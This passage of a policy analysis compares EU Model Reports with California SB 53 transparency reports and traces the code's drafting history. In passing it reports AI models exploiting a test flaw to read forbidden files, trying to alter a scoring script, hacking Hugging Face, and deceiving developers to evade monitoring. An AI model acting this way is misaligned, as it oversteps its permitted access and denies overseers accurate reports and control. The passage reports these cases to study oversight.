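Neither gap proves that OpenAI is breaking the code. The AI Office has access to the full Framework, which may contain manipulation tiers and stricter rules on updates. OpenAI might also file more than it commits to in its public summary. But both the AI Office and outsiders who notice the gaps can ask about them.

### Studies that compare company documents with the code

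Researchers began such comparisons before the code was final. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For each measure under that draft's 16 safety and security commitments, they collected relevant passages from company frameworks, model cards and similar documents. They found passages from at least five companies for most measures.

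This is good evidence that the drafters largely built on practices that some companies already said they followed. It is weaker evidence of how common the practices were, because five companies out of more than a dozen is a minority. A relevant passage may also be only a promise, or may cover only part of a measure. Stelling and colleagues state that they did not assess legal compliance. Their study appeared on 11 July 2025, a day after the final code, so its results do not correspond exactly to the ten commitments in the final text.

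The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) uses the final code. It lists measures from the code alongside the policies of eight companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. For decision-making, for example, it cites Measure 4.2, which covers the decision to proceed, and the measures on responsibility and resources within a company. It names framework documents for the first five companies.

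The comparison mainly shows which companies had a written policy and what it covered. Two of the five documents, Anthropic's from May 2025 and OpenAI's from April 2025, predate the final code, so they cannot show how those companies responded to it. Anthropic announced its compliance framework only in December, after the comparison appeared. Policies also cannot show what a company did with a particular model.

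Readers cannot tell from public documents whether a company filed a Model Report on time, whether the five samples were really random, or whether the AI Office objected to anything. Nor can they judge the quality of the report from the length or detail of the system card. Only the company, the AI Office and anyone they allow to see the report can compare it with the card.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

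Some secrecy is easy to defend. Random samples from a test on acquiring pathogens could contain working instructions, and a full description of a company's security would help thieves plan an attack. Even harmless test questions stop being useful once later models have trained on them. Plans for the next six months would mainly interest competitors.

Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. A company that expects journalists and opposing lawyers to read its report has a reason to write less about its doubts, its failed tests and the weaknesses in its safeguards. The regulator would then learn less from the report.

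Anthropic's September system card suggests that developers can be candid in published documents. Anthropic reported that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have accessed. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" and acknowledged that the model gave undesirable answers to some harmful requests more often than recent models did. But the public can't know what Anthropic left out, and the examples withheld from its August risk report lowered METR's opinion of its monitoring.

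The main argument against secrecy is that outsiders can notice possible mistakes in a company's decisions. One of Anthropic's two stated reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for automated research was that it had not seen AI double the pace of its progress over a sustained period. METR later published an estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. When Anthropic placed its next model below the threshold too, Mowshowitz cited the estimate in objecting. He may be wrong, since 1.9 is still less than 2, but he could make the argument only because Anthropic had published its decision and METR had published its estimate.

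When a report is confidential, the AI Office has to find such problems itself, and the public has to trust that it does. If the AI Office accepted a weak justification, outsiders wouldn't know enough to complain. Companies also decide what to publish in place of the report, and the phrase "sensitive commercial information" is broad enough to cover many unwelcome results.

The arguments for secrecy are strong for samples, test questions, security measures and future plans, but much weaker for risk tiers, safety margins, the conditions under which the justification would fail, and the time and access that outside testers had. In the cyber example, the developer could publish the 50% threshold for tier 2, the 44% result and its allowances for error without helping anyone attack a network. Anthropic's risk reports show that a company can publish a long argument about risk with some passages removed.

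A standard format would make public summaries easier to compare, but it could also keep weak methods in use. When it signed the code, Anthropic wrote that the industry was still developing best practices for assessing these risks and that different risks required different methods. A short list of required facts would still let methods vary and improve. It could include who tested the model, which version they tested, how long they tested it, and how far the result was from the company's own limit.

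Employees are another check on a company whose public account is misleading. Measure 8.3 asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks and reasonably believe it to be true. An engineer who knew that a system card left out a failed test could therefore ask the AI Office to check whether the Model Report included it.

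## California's SB 53 transparency reports compared with the EU reports

In the EU, a company largely decides how much of its Model Report the public sees. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with every new frontier model. The summary can be much less detailed than a Model Report.

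### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its first training run and 3 × 10^25 in later rounds is covered.

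Most of SB 53's duties concerning risk apply only to large frontier developers, which are companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The EU code has no revenue threshold. Under SB 53, a well-funded start-up with no revenue could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a risk assessment.

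The model in the worked timeline took 3.0 × 10^25 operations to train. Its developer would have to submit a full Model Report to the AI Office but would have no reporting duties under California's SB 53.

### What a transparency report contains

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to test or develop the model.

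Every report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own published framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
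- the other steps it took to follow the framework for this model.

The act sets no minimum length for these summaries, and a developer may include them in a system card.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework describes, among other things, the company's risk thresholds, safeguards, use of third parties and protection of unreleased model weights. It also explains when a modified model needs a new transparency report, so the company partly decides when it must report. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

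### How large a risk must be

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- evade the control of its developer or user;
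- act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Harmful manipulation, which every signatory of the EU code must examine, is not on the list.

The single-incident rule excludes some large risks. In the invented cyber example, the developer expected €440 million of damage a year without safeguards, but each attack would cost only €2 million. A thousand separate attacks of that size would not make the risk catastrophic under SB 53, though an attack that disabled many hospitals at once might. The rule on human oversight also excludes a model that only advises a hacker who stays in charge throughout.

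### What the state receives in confidence

SB 53 also requires some confidential reporting. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They must do this every three months, unless they notify the office of another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. According to the California Legislature's bill analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but late amendments required confidential summaries instead.

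All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. All but one of the incidents on the act's list involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

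### Redactions, false statements and penalties

Under SB 53, a developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. These duties are stricter than Measure 10.2 of the code, under which a company can shorten its public summary without showing where it made cuts. But they apply only to redactions, so they don't require a company to disclose that it never included an awkward result in its summary.

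The ban on false statements partly fills this gap. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban extends beyond transparency reports, so it could apply to an interview or a blog post. It does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

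Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that failed to publish its report would break the law, but the act sets no fine for it.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. The same late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and a California Assembly committee analysis describes a version that would have required outside audits from 2030. The final act does not require audits.

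SB 53 gives employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents stronger protection than the code does. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the act to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

### The two regimes point by point

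| Point | SB 53 | EU code | Asks more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act binds everyone it covers | SB 53 |
| Developers covered | Above 10^26 operations; risk summaries only from those with over $500 million in revenue | Signatories with systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue minimum | Code |
| Main reader | The public | The AI Office | SB 53 on openness |
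| Detail | Summaries of assessments and results | All relevant results, methods, samples and a full justification | Code |
| Risks | Three kinds of catastrophe, with a minimum size | Four specified risks and a search for others | Code |
| Outside evaluation | The developer discloses its extent, which may be none | Obligatory for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | Code |
| Deadline | Deployment | Placing on the market, with up to 15 extra business days in some cases | SB 53 |
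| Updates | A new report for a substantially modified model | An update when something undermines the justification, and every six months for the most capable models | Code |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | No Model Report unless the use counts as placing on the market | SB 53 |
| Redaction | Several grounds, with an explanation | Only where national security law requires it | Code |
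| Sanctions | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the AI Act | EU rules |

The gap between the maximum EU fine and California's maximum of $1 million per violation grows with a company's sales. A developer with $20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to 3% of that in the EU, or $600 million, which equals the maximum penalty for 600 violations in California. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, while SB 53 gives no agency the power to stop a release.

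### One test result, two readers

Suppose the developer in the cyber example used 2 × 10^26 operations and earned $800 million last year, so both regimes apply. Suppose it also added a scenario in which the model attacks many hospitals at once, which could count as catastrophic under SB 53.

In California, the developer could write: "We tested whether the model can attack networks on its own. It reached tier 2 of our framework. With our safeguards, we consider the risk of a catastrophe low. An outside security firm also tested the model." This summary seems to cover the assessment, its result and the third party's involvement.

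| Fact | Public in California | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| The model reached tier 2 | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's test gave 31% and the outside firm's gave 44% | Only if the developer chooses | Yes |
| Allowances for error bring the figure to about 60% | Only if the developer chooses | Yes, with the reasoning |
| The model tried to alter the scoring script eight times | Probably not | Yes, with the full runs |
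| The outside firm could not see the model's chain of thought | Only if the developer chooses | Yes |
| A near miss at a hospital four months later | No | Probably, in an updated report |

A member of the public could look up tier 2 in the framework and check whether the developer had promised the right safeguards. But nobody outside the company could tell that the developer's own test had understated the model's abilities by 13 points, or that its first set of safeguards had been too weak.

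If the developer published 31% as the model's success rate while it knew about the 44% figure, the Attorney General could argue that it had violated the ban on misleading statements. Publishing no figures would be safer for the company, but it would leave everyone else with less useful information.

### How developers have met the law

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its plans for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic had endorsed the bill, partly because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning practices such as publishing system cards. OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

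The two companies each use a single public framework for both regimes. OpenAI's is the framework that California law requires it to follow, but in the EU it is only a summary of the full Framework. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible under California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited under the EU code. OpenAI's commitments on updating Model Reports apply only to models under the AI Act.

A company could satisfy both laws with a single report if it published its whole Model Report and added basic facts such as supported languages and a contact address. A California transparency report would not suffice as a Model Report, because it can omit most of what Measures 7.1 to 7.5 require. A company can use the same tests to prepare a public system card and a confidential Model Report.

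In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's older Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported.

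The second, more serious accusation came from the Midas Project, which alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra under its new framework. It had instead rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law.

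OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to the wording of its framework. It commits there to using risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publishing "details" of its assessments, but does not explicitly commit to publishing a tier for each model. Its reporting on loss of control is harder to defend. If OpenAI assessed that risk under its framework, SB 53 requires a summary of the assessment and its result. If it did not, it may have failed to follow the framework. OpenAI could still argue that Astra's system card covers the substance under other headings, since it discusses how hard the model is to monitor. If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million.

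No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public so far. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September after its models hacked Hugging Face, and later subpoenaed the company for more information about its models' security and risks. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* does not report which law the investigation rests on, so the investigation may be unrelated to the missing tiers.

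### Calls for change in California and Washington

The Hugging Face hack exposed a gap in SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack fell below the threshold for a reportable incident. A model can break into another company's systems and steal data without causing the death, injury or catastrophic damage that most of the act's definitions require.

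In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, such as a model getting round another organisation's security and exposing its confidential information.

California does not seem to have adopted this proposal in 2026. The governor's deadline for signing bills was 30 September, and a Carnegie Endowment report in November still listed better incident reporting among the state's unfinished tasks. The state passed laws on independent AI audits. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, the governor's office called them the first standards of their kind in the country. If developers use auditors who meet those standards, the public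 will learn more from the developers' statements that a third party took part.

Federal action could still displace SB 53, which does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that pre-empting the states' differing rules is a stated goal of the US government. But Congress had passed no law overriding SB 53 by early December 2026. The safety commitments that developers made to the White House in September are not binding, and a presidential order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

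OpenAI's June blueprint proposes writing SB 53 and the similar New York and Illinois measures into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. This could make the public summary a national requirement.

### Whether publication or confidential detail works better

The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that under SB 53 the state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they know the most about their models. The state also requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill.

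Public reports let outsiders check a company's commitments. The Midas Project, for example, noticed from public documents that OpenAI's framework had tiers and its system cards did not. If a signatory left its tiers out of a Model Report, only the AI Office could notice. Customers and rival developers can also use the information in public reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

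SB 53's weakness is that companies write the commitments they are held to. A developer that faces a penalty for breaking its framework has a reason to keep the framework vague, and a commitment qualified by "where appropriate and practicable" is hard to break. The code's requirement that developers justify their risk tiers to a regulator addresses this problem better than anything in SB 53.

Supporters of confidential detail can also point out that a true summary may still hide the danger, because a reader who sees "low risk" cannot tell whether the testers had good tools or whether the model tried to cheat. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The AI Office receives test samples whether or not it suspects a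 problem.

The confidential EU report is clearly better for judging how dangerous a model is, because that judgment depends heavily on how testers elicited the model's capabilities and on what the model did in individual runs. A public summary is more useful for holding a company to its commitments.

The AI Office can compare a developer's Model Report with its California summary and ask why a result appears in only one of them. California's Attorney General would normally have to obtain the Model Report from the developer, by subpoena if necessary, to make the same comparison.

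## How the required detail changed from the first draft to the final code

The Model Report took its present form over eight months and three public drafts. The final code requires companies to give the AI Office more raw evidence than the drafts did, such as samples from tests, but fewer explanations of why they trust their methods. Each version required companies to publish less than the one before. Companies lobbied throughout, and the experts who wrote the code attributed several changes to companies' objections. But some of the largest changes went against what companies had asked for.

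### Three drafts in four months

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The second draft followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The final text appeared on 10 July, more than two months after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May.

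Organisations and individuals made 427 written submissions to a consultation before the first draft, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the chairs' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025). The chairs also held separate workshops for model providers and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.

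After the survey on the first draft closed on 28 November, the chairs had three weeks to read 354 submissions and rewrite the text. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* describes the second draft as twice as long as the first and much more detailed. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not yet addressed them.

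Most commitments in the second and third drafts come with a note on what the chairs changed and why. The final code has no such notes, so it is much harder to find out why the chairs made the changes between March and July 2025.

### The report in four versions

| Version | Name and place | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Safety and Security Report, Measure 13 | Had to match the document that the company used internally for its decisions (Measure 13.8) |
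| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Safety and Security Model Report, Commitment 5 | Results with and without safeguards; a clear chain of reasoning; reports by outside assessors; technical documentation; proposed numerical targets |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Model Report, Commitment II.8 | Limits and uncertainty of the assessment; elicitation; testers' qualifications; intended behaviour; no numerical targets |
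| Final code, 10 July 2025 | Model Report, Commitment 7 | All relevant test results; at least five random samples per relevant evaluation; the system prompt; plans for the next six months |

Measure 13.8 would have let the AI Office see the information that a company's decision-makers had. In the cyber example, the developer's first internal draft relied on a success rate of 31%, although an outside firm had measured 44%. If managers had approved the release based on that draft, the AI Office would have found out. Under the final code, the developer could write a better justification after the decision. It would have to describe how it made the decision, but would not have to submit the original document.

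The chairs removed the requirement in the second draft. Some respondents had called it onerous and warned that it would harm internal decision-making. For example, legal departments might insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could start it. The worry is reasonable, since people write less frankly if they expect a regulator to read every memo. But the replacement, a "clear chain of reasoning" from the evidence to the decision, shows only that a company can defend its decision, not that it made the decision for those reasons.

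### What the third draft required

Commitment II.8 of the third draft is the most detailed of the earlier versions of the reporting duty. It has seven measures:

- II.8.1 made the level of detail proportionate to the risk. The report also had to be detailed enough for the AI Office to understand how the company had assessed and reduced the risk, and had to explain why its level of detail was sufficient.
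- II.8.2 required a clear chain of reasoning for the release, with a safety margin, the conditions under which the reasoning would fail, and any influence of outside assessors.
- II.8.3 covered the risk assessment and the safeguards.
- II.8.4 required available reports by outside assessors and security reviewers, or an explanation of why no outside assessor took part.
- II.8.5 covered improvements in algorithms that could change the risks from AI more widely.
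- II.8.6 required a specification of how the company intended the model to behave.
- II.8.7 set out when and how to update the report.

Measure II.8.3, the longest, required every company to explain which risks it had selected, how it had estimated them, the limits and uncertainties of its assessment, and how it had elicited the model's capabilities in each evaluation. The company also had to describe its testers' qualifications and resources, the effect and limits of its safeguards, and how it took account of products built on the model. If it relied on an earlier model's assessment, it had to justify doing so.

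Companies that were not small or medium-sized had five further reporting duties. They had to explain why each evaluation was state of the art, how valid and reproducible it was, and how well it covered the model's expected uses. They also had to report the results of exploratory research and open-ended testing, and make best efforts to list the tools and practices they had shared with others.

The final code added requirements for companies to report all relevant test results, describe the tasks and scoring, and compare scores with human performance. Measure II.8.3 of the third draft did not expressly require any of this, so a company could have written at length about a test's validity and still left readers unsure what the model had been asked to do.

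### The numerical targets

The second draft suggested key performance indicators, many with numerical targets, to measure whether a company was keeping its commitments. The chairs labelled these indicators "potential", and the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* called them preliminary examples.

| Subject | Target in the second draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
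| Evaluations for the highest risk tier re-run every six months | 100% | Report updated every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Evaluations for the highest tier that someone has reproduced | 50% | Evaluations must be reproducible, but no share must actually be reproduced |
| Evaluations reported with their uncertainty | 100% | Margins of error not mentioned in Measure 7.3 |
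| Evaluations with high internal and external validity | 75% | Required throughout the full assessment |
| State-of-the-art evaluations for the highest tier | 80% | Required, except where a simpler test can rule out the risk |
| Engineering hours on elicitation for the highest tier, relative to the largest internal non-safety project | 75% | State-of-the-art elicitation, with no target for hours |
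| Research hours spent on exploratory safety research | 10% | No target |
| Risks compared with and without safeguards | 100% | Comparison required |

Some targets were lower for less dangerous tiers or smaller companies. For instance, companies would have re-run 50% of the evaluations for lower tiers every six months, and small companies would have had no target for exploratory research.

The AI Office had encouraged such indicators. In its survey on the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), it repeatedly asked respondents which indicator they would add to a measure. But the third draft removed them all. The chairs wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead and told readers not to expect indicators in the final code.

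Their main reason was that companies could game the targets. A company with six evaluations for its highest tier, four of them state of the art, would score 67%. It could reach the 80% target by dropping one of the two older tests, but the AI Office would then have less evidence. A company with four difficult evaluations that nobody had reproduced could add four simple public benchmarks that others had already reproduced, and reach 50%. Targets below 100% also suggest that some failures are acceptable, even where the underlying measure covers every evaluation.

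This reason does not work well for the uncertainty target, because a company could not meet a 100% target by adding or dropping tests. It would have to state the uncertainty of every test. It might do so badly, but the AI Office could at least see the attempt. In the cyber example, the developer would have had to report a margin of error of around 11 percentage points for its 31% figure. The third draft kept a duty to explain the level of uncertainty in evaluation results, but Measure 7.3 of the final code does not list that duty.

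The chairs gave a different reason for dropping the target on engineering hours. They considered it unsuitable for the size and structure of many providers, and insufficient. Hours are a poor measure of elicitation because a team with good automated tools may achieve more in a week than another does in a month.

### More evidence, fewer explanations

The final code kept the idea that detail should be proportionate to risk, but moved it to a recital. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 no longer require the report to explain why it is detailed enough. The longer list of what the report must include partly makes up for this. For example, a company can't easily defend leaving out how it scored a test when Measure 7.3 expressly requires a description of the scoring.

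The final code more clearly reduced what the Model Report must explain about methods. The third draft would have required a large developer's report to discuss the internal validity, external validity and reproducibility of every evaluation. The final code moved much of this detail, along with a company's reasons for choosing a method, to the file that the AI Office receives only on request. It also no longer expressly requires the report to cover the internal testers' qualifications.

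The definition of "state of the art" also changed. In the second draft, an evaluation method qualified if most AI safety researchers would accept it as one of the best indicators of a model's abilities, tendencies or effects. The third draft relied on industry consensus or confirmation by the AI Office. The final code defines the term as the forefront of research that goes beyond best practice. This gives the industry less control than the third draft did, but it is vaguer than a list approved by the AI Office would be.

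The clearest gain is the requirement to include raw samples in the Model Report. The rule on five random samples and the related duties first appear in the final code, and they let the AI Office check part of a company's account against what the model did. The second draft mentioned close inspection of trajectories only as one way to show that an evaluation was valid. The third draft added the secure release of evaluation data to the AI Office as one way to show reproducibility.

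The second draft required companies to compare a model's risks with and without safeguards. The third draft required this comparison only "as appropriate", after the chairs accepted that a company cannot always remove a safeguard, for instance one it built into the model's early training. The final code again requires a comparison, but with the fully elicited model.

The final code also added the system prompt to the report's specification of the model's behaviour. It requires companies to keep the supporting file for at least ten years after release, whereas the third draft required them to keep documentation for 12 months after a model's retirement. Under the third draft, a company that withdrew a model two years after release could have deleted its records a year later.

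### How outside evaluation became the rule

In the second draft, a company needed outside assessors for a risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. The third draft required outside assessment of every systemic risk the company had identified, but exempted models similar to existing safe ones. The final code kept this broad duty.

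The chairs had tried to balance opposing demands. In their notes on the second draft, they reported that providers feared outside assessment would become an approval system and doubted there were enough qualified assessors. Other participants wanted compulsory testing before release. The third draft partly addressed the concern about too few assessors by delaying the assessment duty until 2 November 2025. It also let a company refuse assessors who would not protect its confidential information.

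Under the second draft, a company that rejected an assessor's conclusions or recommendations would have had to specify its disagreement in its report to the AI Office. Later versions kept only the duty to explain whether and how outside assessors influenced the decision. In the cyber example, the developer would have had to state clearly that it disagreed with the security firm's 44%, but the final code does not require it to list its objections.

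The second draft called for giving outsiders "secure and non-restrictive access" to models after release. The third draft replaced this with access through an online interface and let companies select applicants by published criteria. But it also added free access to versions without some of their safeguards, which can reveal much more than the public version. The final code kept both the selection of applicants and the access to less protected versions.

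A suggested indicator in the second draft let a company delay publication of an outsider's findings for up to 60 days. The third draft cut this to 30 days, and the final code changed it to 30 business days.

### Less for the public

From the beginning, providers objected that publishing Model Reports was overly burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. In response, the second draft let them remove some sensitive commercial information and publish a system card instead. But they still had to publish something about every model, and one suggested indicator set a deadline of five days after release.

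The third draft required publication only where necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The chairs justified this as a better fit with the AI Act. A company that did publish could use a summary, but the summary had to describe the company's methods, results, reasons for releasing the model, and safeguards.

The final code reduced the public summary to high-level descriptions of results and safeguards, and exempted similarly safe or safer models from the summary requirement. The same round of drafting added test samples to what the AI Office receives, so the gap between what the office sees and what the public sees became much wider.

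### Deadlines, updates and internal use

The second draft encouraged companies to submit their reports two weeks before release, but required them only by release. The chairs explained that companies had feared an earlier deadline would suggest a need for approval. The third draft dropped the encouragement, and the final code allows some companies an extra 15 business days for the full report. The AI Office may therefore receive most of the evidence three weeks after release, rather than two weeks before it as the second draft encouraged.

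The rules on updates followed a different trend. The second draft called for a new risk assessment at least every six months while a model was in use. The third draft replaced this fixed cycle with updates after material changes, which the chairs said would avoid unnecessary work. The final code restored the six-month cycle for the most capable models, with exceptions, and kept the updates after material changes.

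Earlier drafts also paid more attention to models that a company used only internally. The second draft required companies to document their evidence in a Model Report before deploying a model "internally or externally", although its main reporting duty covered only models for the EU market. The third draft asked companies to consider notifying the AI Office if they put a very capable model into significant internal use or used one solely to develop another model. The final code requires a Model Report before a company places a model on the market. The AI Office might have heard earlier about some unreleased research models if the chairs had kept and strengthened the wording on internal use.

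### From similar models to safe reference models

The relief for models that resemble earlier ones changed in name and scope. The second draft encouraged companies to reuse what they knew about "similar models". Two models were similar if their architecture, training, capabilities, uses and safeguards matched so closely that most AI safety researchers would expect a very similar risk profile. Nobody would normally measure that majority opinion. A company in doubt could ask the AI Office.

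The third draft split the relief in two. Companies could reuse the assessment of a "safe originator model" for a "safely derived model", which had to come directly from it, for example through fine-tuning. A model that was similarly safe to another, or safer, could skip outside assessment before release even if the two had no common origin. The chairs warned that a broad definition could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback.

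The final code merged these ideas into the comparison with a "safe reference model". The new model no longer has to be derived from the older one, even to qualify for relief from duties other than outside testing. The cut-off date for older reference models moved from 2 May to 10 July 2025, which made models such as Claude Opus 4, released in late May, eligible.

The final code loosened one important condition for treating a model as similarly safe. Under the third draft, a model with additional capabilities or affordances did not qualify, so giving the small model in the cyber example a web browser would have disqualified it. Under the final code, the developer may argue that the browser does not materially increase a particular risk. The final code also requires a safety margin for the comparison, which reduces but does not eliminate the danger of a loophole.

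### The evidence on lobbying

Companies had considerable bargaining power because the code is voluntary. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reports that several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (Kutterer and Karathanasis, 2025) describes a debate overshadowed by conflicting interests and growing political pressure.

Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* makes the stronger accusation that the Commission gave a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version late in the drafting. Unequal access would be a serious flaw in a process meant for more than 1,000 participants. But the article is a critical commentary, and privileged access does not show which passages a company managed to change.

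Two watchdog groups, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, alleged conflicts of interest in the drafting. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported in June that they were taking a formal complaint to the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho. Their allegation is about the drafting process and does not link any particular company to a change in the Model Report.

The companies' own papers are better evidence of what they wanted, and several are in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister). One of them, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, criticises the code as overly prescriptive and probably comes from Google. It belongs to a lobbying project described in the Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025). That version of the project page has the same time stamp, to the second, as Google Germany's register entry, *Detailansicht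 des Registereintrags* (2025).

An earlier Lobbyregister page on the same project lists a 102-page statement to Germany's economics ministry, dated 15 January 2025, the day feedback on the second draft closed. The lobbying reached a national government as well as the chairs.

The register also contains *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which makes the most specific attack on fixed updates and outside access. It objects to three requirements in particular:

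- Targets for engineering hours would lock in current methods and discourage automation.
- Reports every six months on whether a company followed its Framework, and whether the Framework was adequate, would divert safety staff to redundant paperwork.
- "Non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators would go far beyond current practice.

The paper names no author, and nobody has confirmed who wrote it. The same is true of *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which called for outside assessment to be voluntary. The register number of this later paper is a weak clue to its author. It appears to contain the date 8 April 2025, when Microsoft Deutschland changed its entry in the Lobbyregister, according to the register's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). Other organisations may also have changed their entries that day.

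European digital trade associations made a broader complaint in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), a letter calling for a "balanced, effective and pragmatic" code. According to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, twelve associations were behind the letter, and they still found the third draft's reporting obligations too cumbersome.

### Which changes companies caused

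The table compares these demands with the chairs' explanations. "Cause" means the chairs attributed a change to providers' feedback. "Coincidence" means a change at least partly matched a known industry demand, but no public evidence connects the two. "Neither" means a change matched no known demand or went against one.

| Change | Industry demand | Chairs' stated reason | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
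| Report need not match the internal document (second draft) | No public paper known | Respondents found the rule onerous and feared its effect on internal decisions | Probably cause, though the respondents are unnamed |
| Easier publication rules (second draft) | Less disclosure | Providers' feedback | Cause |
| Report due only at release (second draft) | No approval system | Providers' concerns | Cause |
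| No numerical targets (third draft) | No target for engineering hours | Risk of gaming; hours unsuitable for many providers | Coincidence |
| No six-monthly check on whether the company followed its Framework (third draft) | Removal | Too much paperwork, a concern "in particular" of providers | Cause |
| No "non-restrictive" outside access (third draft) | Removal | Stakeholders' concerns | Probably cause, though the stakeholders are unnamed |
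| Outside assessment for every identified risk (third draft) | Voluntary assessment | No specific reason for the extension | Neither |
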